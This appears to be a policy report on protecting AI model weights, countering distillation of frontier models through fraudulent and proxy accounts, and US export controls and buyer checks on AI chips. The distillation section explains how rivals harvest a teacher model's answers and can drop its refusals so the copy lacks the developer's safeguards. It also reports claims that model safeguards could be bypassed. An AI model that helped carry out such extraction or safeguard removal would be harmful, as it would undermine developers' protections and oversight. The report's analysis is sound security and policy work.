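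Anyone who obtains a leaked model still needs chips to run it. Loading a 200-gigabyte model takes at least three H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and serving it to millions of users takes thousands. Leakage therefore saves a rival much of the cost of training the model but very little of the cost of running it. The stolen copy also becomes outdated quickly, since the leading developers replace their models every few months.

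### Theft of weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a widely used 2024 study of this risk by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw. It defines five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The fifth would stop the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues concluded that no developer could reach the fifth level at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

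Developers have set themselves lower targets. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and left sophisticated insiders and state-backed operations out of scope. One of its measures caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, so copying it out at ten megabits per second would take more than 18 days, giving security staff time to notice.

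The best-known leaks of model weights happened after developers had shared them with outsiders, not through hacking. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old model. In both cases, only an agreement protected the weights. According to the *New York Times*, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.

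These cases reveal little about how often model weights are stolen. A competent thief would leave no trace and would have no reason to publish the weights, so a short list of public cases is weak evidence that weights are safe.

### The Linwei Ding case

In the most fully documented insider theft of AI technology, a Google software engineer took information about hardware and software rather than model weights. Google hired the engineer, Linwei Ding, in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology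 officer of one young Chinese company and founded another.

He had taken the means of building a training system rather than a finished model. This is less useful at first, but it could help a company train many models of its own.

Prosecutors said in the original 2024 indictment that he pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads went on for a year. A cap on outbound traffic would hardly have slowed him, because a thousand documents contain far less data than a large model's weights.

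A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trial evidence showed that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

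On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The sentence was light, since each trade-secret count carried up to ten years. The fine was $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

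This insider was disorganised and still copied files for a year, so a careful one could presumably do better. But Google probably guarded its engineering documents less closely than a leading developer guards its weights today.

### Weights in foreign data centres

Developers also store copies of their models' weights in other countries, to give customers there faster responses or because a government wants its data kept within its borders. With each copy, more people could gain access to the weights, including local technicians, the cloud company's administrators, and officials who can order the operator to give them physical access to the servers.

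Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. But ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so an administrator with enough control of a machine may be able to read them from its memory. Protected hardware can reduce this risk. Without it, the developer relies on the data centre's staff, much as Mistral relied on its customer's employees.

### How distillation works

A rival can use distillation to copy a model's skills without breaking into the developer's systems. The rival (or its contractor) writes many questions that exercise some skill, such as fixing faulty code, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It then throws out the bad answers, which is easy for code because a program either passes its tests or fails. Finally, it trains its own model, called the student, to produce the remaining answers.

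For each word in the teacher's answer, the student assigns a probability *p* that this word comes next, and its error is −ln *p*. The error is about 3.0 if the student gave the teacher's word a 5% chance, and about 0.7 if it gave it a 50% chance. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error over all the saved answers, until the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

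A developer that distils its own model can use the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. An outsider usually gets only the text, which carries less information per word, so the outsider needs more answers. The outsider can also have the teacher grade several answers written by the student, then train the student on the grades. This can help the student improve on work that the teacher never did itself.

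DeepSeek's own research shows how well a model can learn from another model's answers. In January 2025 it trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard American mathematics contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47%.

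A model trained on another model's answers mostly gains the abilities that the questions cover. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters thought these models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. Narrower tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but gained little or nothing on tasks that the training data barely covered. Factual knowledge transfers poorly because the new model sees only the facts that come up in the answers. A small model may also lack the capacity to do what a large one does.

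The teacher model's refusals may not transfer to the student either. A rival has no reason to ask thousands of questions the teacher will refuse, and it can delete any refusals it collects. The student would then learn the skill without the developer's restrictions on using it.

### What the developers reported

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 it wrote to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, including by going through third parties that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI did not publish how many accounts or exchanges were involved.

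Google's threat-intelligence group reported the same month that more than 100,000 prompts had been used in a campaign to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. Google said it had spotted the campaign as it happened and reduced the risk. It blamed such attempts on private companies and researchers around the world, and did not name a Chinese laboratory.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gives the most detailed account. The company said three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

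| Developer | Exchanges | What the questions targeted | What the attribution rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe rewording | Request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing against its product plans |

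According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to explain, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers for use in training. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train a model to steer away from such subjects. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic discovered the activity. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

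Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, and that other companies saw the same actors in some cases. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It also competes with the three companies and supports export controls, so it has a commercial and a political interest in the conclusion. But the claims are specific enough that publishing a false one would be risky.

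The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had learned from web pages, which may contain text that other models wrote. That reply concerned a different DeepSeek model and alleged copying from OpenAI, so it doesn't settle what Anthropic reported five months later.

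Developers also routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic objects to the false accounts, the access from a barred region and the use of its models' answers to build a competitor.

### How much distillation contributed

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, while DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, argued soon after the announcement that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much to its main models, though he took the other two campaigns more seriously.

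DeepSeek's published research used 800,000 examples to turn ordinary small models into strong reasoners. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were about a fifth of that number, which might help with one narrow skill but could hardly account for a whole model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were about 16 times the 800,000, enough to make a real difference to a coding model.

This comparison is rough. An exchange could be a one-word grade or a long programming session. Anthropic doesn't say how long the exchanges were, how many answers the companies kept, or how their models would have scored without those answers. The only good test would be to train the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies could do that.

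Anthropic writes that the three developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The figures make that plausible for MiniMax and perhaps for Moonshot, at least in the skills those companies targeted. The figures do not support the claim for DeepSeek, unless it sent much more traffic that Anthropic missed or that went to other companies' models.

### Access through resellers

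Because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the laboratories reached it through proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere and resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, some directly with Anthropic and some through cloud platforms that offer Claude. It opened new accounts to replace those that Anthropic closed.

This is hard to catch partly because the exchanges are spread over so many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 700 per account, which a programmer who uses Claude every day could reach within a few weeks. A limit on each account would have to be so low that it would also frustrate the developer's best customers.

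Proxies also serve people who are not distilling anything. Anthropic found that one proxy had mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to spot. A programmer in Shanghai who pays a reseller for help with a website breaks the same regional restriction as a laboratory distilling a model, but takes nothing of strategic value. Blocking the whole proxy stops both, so a developer that wants to stop only the laboratory has to separate their traffic.

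Resale brings another risk, since the proxy handles every question and answer. It could save them and sell the collection to a laboratory that has never had an account with the developer. The developer would see only ordinary people using the model normally, so monitoring account behavior would not reveal the distillation.

### The developers' checks and what they cost

Developers look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is harmless, but it is not normal for hundreds of coordinated accounts to send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same skill. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing exposed DeepSeek's accounts.

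Honest users can produce similar patterns. A university group testing how well Claude analyses data may also send thousands of near-identical prompts from several accounts. Because fraudulent accounts are rare, even an accurate detector will flag many honest users. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts will be honest. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest accounts, that would still be about 10,000, and blocking them would lock many people out of a tool they may use for work.

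Developers can also check customers' identities before giving them access to a model. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to provide a government identity document before they can use its most advanced models through its programming interface. Anthropic says it has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters used those routes most. The extra paperwork therefore falls on the students, researchers and young companies those programmes were meant to help. An identity check also confirms only that a real person opened the account, and a reseller can pay someone to do that.

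Ownership rules deal with companies that register abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other unsupported regions, wherever it operates. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule depends on accurate ownership records, and it does not bar a company that is effectively controlled from those regions through a minority stake.

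Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training other models. OpenAI shows users a summary of its reasoning models' working instead of the full text, and it gave competition as one of its reasons. This makes it harder for customers to find out why an answer is wrong. Anthropic says it is working on safeguards of this kind that would not make Claude worse for legitimate customers. This is difficult because clear, complete explanations are useful both to customers and for training other models.

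Finally, developers share warning signs with each other and with cloud companies, so that a network banned by one can't simply move to another. This measure probably burdens honest users the least, unless a developer passes on a mistaken suspicion and several companies act on it.

### The control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first US export control written for model weights. The control, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Training a model at that threshold would take about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40% of peak speed, or nearly four months on 25,000 H100s. The threshold was about 30 times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3.

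Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that the control required a licence to export covered weights to any country, and that BIS would presume refusal for companies based outside the United States and a group of close allies such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. An exception let companies from the allied countries receive weights without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on and kept them in a facility that met BIS's security rules. The control also covered weights made abroad, because BIS treated controlled American chips as a major component of the plant that produced the weights.

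BIS exempted published weights from the control, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is freely available. It also meant that the control would cover fewer closed models each time someone released a stronger open one.

Another provision covered training inside the United States. If a cloud company helped the American subsidiary of a company based outside the allied group train a covered model, the cloud company had to treat this as a red flag and ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad.

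Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it would not enforce it. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect, and that the announcement was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. BIS did not remove 4E091 until 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports.

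The control could have made developers more careful about where they kept their model weights, but it would not have affected distillation, because a distiller never receives the weights.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

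Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had extensive fraud checks, but a payment card or business address doesn't establish a person's nationality.

A second letter, on 26 June, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The German broadcaster DW reported that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

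The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that certain exports need a licence. It had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The head of BIS later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

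The legal basis was also new. The letter cited the rule on military intelligence and a power in the 2018 export-control statute to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown points out that the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreigner. The letter also required the department to treat an answer sent over the internet as an export of the model. BIS had long said that software is not exported when foreigners use it on an American server without downloading it.

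An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lifting the controls made the dispute much less urgent, but whether access to a model is an export remains unsettled.

### The law that still applies

No published US control applies specifically to model weights now that 4E091 is gone. Unpublished weights are probably still subject to the general export rules, so a developer would need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List or to Chinese military intelligence. The developer may not need one to send them to an ordinary company in Shanghai. The department can still write another letter naming a particular model or recipient, and Mayer Brown notes that the department could also publish a temporary control on models that meet stated technical criteria.

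Anyone who steals weights can also be prosecuted for trade-secret theft, as Ding was, whether or not export rules cover the weights. Prosecution works best against someone who lives in the United States, and it does little to retrieve the stolen copy.

Distillation is harder to fit into existing law. On BIS's older view, the distiller receives no export. Copyright probably doesn't help either, because the US Copyright Office does not register machine-written text that has no human author, and developers' terms generally give customers the rights to the model's answers. A US developer can rely mostly on its contract, which forbids using those answers to build a competing model, and perhaps on fraud laws if someone opened accounts under false names. It could sue on either ground, but it would have to prove who was behind the proxy and then collect from a company in China.

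## Declarations by buyers and checks on who they are

A chip seller mostly learns who will use its chips, and for what, by asking the buyer for a written statement, which is one kind of attestation. A complete attestation has five parts: a claim, someone who makes it, evidence for it, someone who checks the evidence, and a penalty if the claim is false. Many attestations lack one or two of these. For example, a buyer who signs a form promising "civilian use only" has made a claim and may risk a penalty, but has supplied no evidence, and there may be no one assigned to look for any.

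A declaration is an attestation that a person or company signs. Chips can also produce attestations, through a process called hardware attestation. Avellar and Grunewald explain that each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key that lets it prove its identity.

| Part | Signed declaration | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | These 400 chips will detect fraud for Malaysian banks | This is a particular genuine chip, in some cases running particular software |
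| Who makes it | An officer of the buyer | The chip |
| Evidence | Contracts, accounts, company filings | A reply that requires the chip's secret key |
| Who checks it | The seller, an auditor or BIS | Anyone who can verify the manufacturer's keys |
| Penalty | Fines, prison, loss of future supplies | None for the chip, though its owner may have to explain a failed check |

Hardware attestation is much harder to forge than a buyer's declaration, but it covers far less. It can prove that a chip is a particular H100, but not who owns the company that bought it. Export licences depend heavily on who owns the buyer and what the chips will be used for, so a person still has to vouch for those facts and someone else has to check them.

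### Ratings for ten kinds of check

Avellar and Grunewald sort the possible checks by whether they verify a chip's location, its user or its use. They describe ten methods they think could be put into practice within about a year.

| Method | What it verifies | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
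| On-site inspection | Location | Established | High | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Recalling random chips | Location | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing a chip's replies | Location | Novel | High | Not invasive |
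| Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks | User | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of the seller's KYC checks | User | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Use | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audit of the computing power a cloud supplies | Use | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The two researchers based the effectiveness ratings on their own judgement and did not test any of the methods. They considered three kinds of adversary: well-funded groups linked to a state, companies that buy through shells, and brokers set up to supply barred customers. "High" means all three would find the check difficult to evade. "Low" means a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it without help.

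Only location checks are rated "High" in the table. That is discouraging for declarations, which are mostly about users and uses. Even the "High" for on-site inspection looks too high, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. The researchers know about those servers and tell inspectors to check that the machines work and examine the labels for tampering. Their rating seems to assume that inspectors do both.

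### Checking one buyer, step by step

Suppose a Malaysian company wants 50 servers to detect fraud for local banks. The seller starts with an end-use statement. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the customer describe its business, say what work it plans to run and where, and acknowledge the prohibited uses. The seller also collects the company's registration number, its owners and their shares, its directors, the address of the data centre, and a promise that no army or weapons programme will use the chips. Specific details are more useful than the promise because the seller can check them. "AI and cloud services" could describe almost anything, but if the company names four banks, the seller can call them.

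The seller then screens every name against US government lists. These include the Entity List, the Treasury Department's sanctions lists, people whom BIS has barred from exporting, foreign companies whose good faith BIS could not confirm, and known military end users. Software can do this in seconds. But screening only catches buyers who use their own names, and a company registered last month won't be on any list.

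To check who owns a buyer, most exporters collect general company information, and some compare it with the local business registry. For high-risk deals, Avellar and Grunewald want sellers to also use commercial services that search corporate filings for links to listed companies. These services depend on the quality of their data, so BIS may eventually have to accredit them. Even a perfect search only identifies the owners on the day of the sale, so it would miss a Chinese investor who buys a Malaysian customer six months later.

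The next step is to compare the declared use with the buyer's actual business, using registry filings, annual reports and accounts. The 50 servers cost roughly $13 million. If the company's accounts show $2 million in revenue and no income from banks, somebody else is probably paying. A customer can falsify the records it hands over, so the researchers would give this job to an accredited auditor who knows the country.

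A comparison like this might have stopped a scheme alleged in a November 2025 indictment. According to Morrison Foerster, prosecutors allege that the defendants ordered AI chips through a Florida front company called Janford Realtor and faked contracts to make it look as if the customers were in Malaysia and Thailand. An order for AI chips from an estate agent should prompt questions. The method still gets a "Low" because a better-prepared buyer would use a front company with a plausible business.

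Finally, under the proposal, BIS audits the seller's own checks. The seller uploads a report on each customer that buys more than a set number of chips. BIS software compares these reports with export licences and shipping records, and flags any large customer without a report. BIS officers then review the high-risk cases. The comparison with shipping records is essential because a seller could otherwise avoid scrutiny by not reporting a customer.

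Avellar and Grunewald argue that any single method can be evaded, but that the costs to a smuggler add up when several are used together. Combining methods works best when they fail for different reasons. A convincing front company, with real directors, clean accounts and a lease, could pass the end-use statement, the screening and the business comparison, because all three rely on the company's paperwork. The audit would not catch this, because the seller would have done everything properly.

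### Who would do the checking

BIS could carry out many of these checks itself, but it is short of staff. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the bureau has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and that approvals take months. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, reportedly insists on personally examining nearly every application. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23% for 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this much funding would be enough.

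Exporters have more staff and know the customer better, but they lose money when a sale falls through. The day after the Super Micro indictment, FDD, a Washington think tank, published a policy brief titled *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026).

BIS could instead accredit private auditors to collect documents, trace owners, compare declared uses with buyers' actual businesses and inspect data centres. It would then keep its own staff for suspicious cases. No such accreditation system exists yet.

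Auditors chosen and paid by the exporter would also have a conflict of interest, since an auditor who keeps blocking sales may not be hired again. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to exporters and disqualifying any who miss problems that a later inspection finds.

### The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips

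The US government runs a large export programme that relies on declarations. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed licence applications for certain sales to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's B200.

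Only shipments from the United States qualify. The law firm Baker McKenzie links this to a 25% tariff that President Trump imposed at the same time. Chips made in Taiwan enter the United States, are charged the tariff, and then go on to China.

An exporter has to supply nine certifications. Four concern the chips and the American market:

- The exporter reports the chip's specifications and how many it has shipped to customers in the United States.
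- Sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- The total computing power sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers in the same chip.
- An independent laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves, though it may test a sample.

The other five concern the buyer:

- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and no barred party will get remote access to them.
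- The buyer has described how it checks its own customers.
- The exporter has listed the intended remote users with ties to China, Russia and certain other countries.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to users whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Nor will it give barred parties remote access to the trained algorithms.
- The exporter has described the physical security at the buyer's site.

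The testing laboratory is the only independent checker the rule requires. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can disqualify it at any time for any reason. These would be good terms for accredited auditors too. But the laboratory checks the fact least in doubt, which is what kind of chip is being sold. Although BIS said when it announced the rule that the testing would verify "performance and security", the rule itself lists technical specifications such as processing power and memory. Testing these can confirm that a chip is an H200, but it can't show how a buyer in China will use it.

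The exporter depends largely on the buyer itself for facts about the buyer. The exporter signs the certification, but the buyer supplies the names of its remote users, who may have given the buyer false information. The exporter therefore takes on what ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* calls "certification risk". BIS does not seem to have expected the inquiries to take long. It estimated that the rule would bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That is too little time to trace the owners of a cloud company's customers, though agencies often treat these estimates as a formality.

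The KYC condition also requires a Chinese cloud company to turn away its own country's armed forces. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so the company may not be free to turn them away, and it would have little reason to tell an American supplier that it had served them.

The condition on weights is unclear about whether publishing a model trained on licensed H200s would count as a transfer. This matters for Alibaba, which rents out computing capacity and also publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models.

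#### What is known about compliance

Freifeld (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* on 4 February that the government was willing to approve a sale to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not yet accepted the KYC requirement as drafted. Six days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing that Nvidia "must live with" the licence terms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on use, he deferred to the President.

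Licensing figures are normally confidential, but a House committee released some in November. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A company on that list can still pass the certification, because the list is separate from the BIS definition of a military end user.

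The same records show that a limit per buyer can be hard to apply when one buyer owns another. In March, US officials were considering a cap of 75,000 chips per Chinese company, counting Nvidia's and AMD's chips together, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). By May, BIS had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance and 75,000 AMD chips for a wholly owned ByteDance subsidiary. Tencent and one of its subsidiaries received the same approvals. Officials may have dropped the idea of a combined cap. If they hadn't, they were counting a parent and its subsidiary as two buyers, which they tell sellers not to do.

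Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, cites a report by the news site The Information that Kessler pushed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two people familiar with the matter said he sometimes did so over the objections of other departments. If that is right, some declarations may have received less scrutiny than the rule suggests.

Kessler told Congress in July that chip exports to China had been "minimal", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. The first deliveries arrived in August, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By then, Beijing was holding back imports to reduce its reliance on American technology.

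Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At around $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, which fits with Reuters' finding that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. But Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, more than seven times the number sold that quarter. Perhaps Nvidia doesn't book a sale until the buyer accepts the goods, but the public figures aren't enough to tell.

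Keeping those stored chips in Hong Kong may well be consistent with the licences, since Hong Kong counts as part of China. But a buyer that moved its chips to its own data centre in Malaysia would need a new licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. For the chips that did reach the mainland, approvals and sales figures can't show whether buyers have kept their promises about use.

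### The order for 750 servers

In March 2026, U.S. federal prosecutors in Georgia filed a criminal complaint charging Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China through Thailand. The three men are presumed innocent.

The complaints allege that in October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China or any other country under the stricter export rules. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

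The deal began to fail when English, ahead of a compliance review, asked the seller to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip maker then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and couldn't. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, the chip maker's suspicions led the seller to put the order on hold and refund the payment. BIS had meanwhile received an anonymous tip with screenshots of emails about the deal.

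In April 2024, English allegedly ordered 500 servers from the same seller for a different Thai company and signed an End User Certification naming that company as the end user. That sale also fell through.

Nvidia told CRN that the case "shows that our due diligence process works well". It did work here, because the chip maker itself tried to find the customer. The signed certificate had been on file for months by then and had not stopped the scheme. Investigators also learned of the scheme partly because the alleged conspirators carelessly showed the seller who was involved. A front company with a receptionist in Bangkok and emails that hid who was involved might have got further.

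### Why false papers still matter

A false certificate can still help to convict the person who signed it. US export rules forbid false statements to BIS, including those made indirectly through a seller. The certificates give prosecutors two signed statements to compare with the group's text messages, where they would otherwise have to piece together what English claimed about the destination from emails and conversations. In one exchange, Kelly said the seller wanted more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue, and English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." In another, Zheng told Kelly to leave China out of a message to possible partners, and added that if they only talked about it, "no one can hold it as evidence" against them.

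Other messages may help the defence. CRN reports that English wrote that he wanted an assurance "in writing" that nothing illegal was going on. His lawyers could argue that he was deceived too, and prosecutors could reply that he wanted a declaration of his own to hide behind.

Declarations also give investigators names and addresses to check. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people with exporting AI chips to China through a California company, ALX Solutions, which had shipped through Singapore and Malaysia. Morrison Foerster notes that the company failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. BIS could make that check only because the papers named an end user. A certificate also helps honest sellers show that the buyer lied to them, provided they didn't ignore red flags.

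But liability comes late. English signed the first certificate in October 2023, and prosecutors didn't charge him until 29 months later. If the servers had reached China, they could have been training models for most of that time. Liability also depends on where the signer is. English lives in Atlanta, but a director of a Thai front company might never face an American court.

BIS can directly punish a foreign company that depends on American supplies. In April 2018 it banned the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American goods for seven years, after ZTE made false statements to the agency. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks, and BIS lifted the ban that summer in return for a $1 billion penalty and other conditions. In July 2026, a ZTE unit was among the latest companies to get US approval to buy advanced AI chips, Shepardson and Freifeld report. ZTE therefore has a good reason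 to be careful about what it signs, but a front company created for a single order has no future purchases to lose.

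## Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can check a buyer's declaration of where its chips are against the chips themselves. That makes location easier to check than ownership or purpose, for which most of the evidence is paperwork. Inspectors can visit a data centre, watch it by video, ask the owner to send in a few chips, or measure how quickly the chips respond to a signal.

### On-site inspections

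Under the procedure Avellar and Grunewald propose, the data centre first sends in its export licence, a list of the chips' serial numbers, a map of its racks, and records of when the chips arrived. It also names the people who will show the inspectors around. The inspectors then pick chips at random, check their serial numbers against the list, and take photographs that record the time and place.

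The guides' names matter because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Matching serial numbers isn't enough, because the dummy servers in that case had swapped stickers. A stronger check is to switch a machine on and verify its chips' identity using their built-in keys, a test that a dummy would fail. This takes longer, so the two researchers would use it to confirm the results of the serial number check. It also requires power, and the owner of a warehouse full of boxed servers might say, perhaps truthfully, that the building doesn't have enough for them yet.

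Inspections can be useful even without a list, since anyone can see that a hall with room for 500 servers doesn't hold 5,000.

Inspections work better on short notice, since an owner with weeks of warning has time to prepare a deception. But BIS officers have no right to enter a foreign building and generally need the host government's cooperation, so surprise visits are hard to arrange. Even a perfect inspection can only confirm where the chips are that day, and they could be moved the next morning. BIS also has few people to send. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore reserve visits for high-risk exports and for sites where another check has raised suspicion.

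### Video checks

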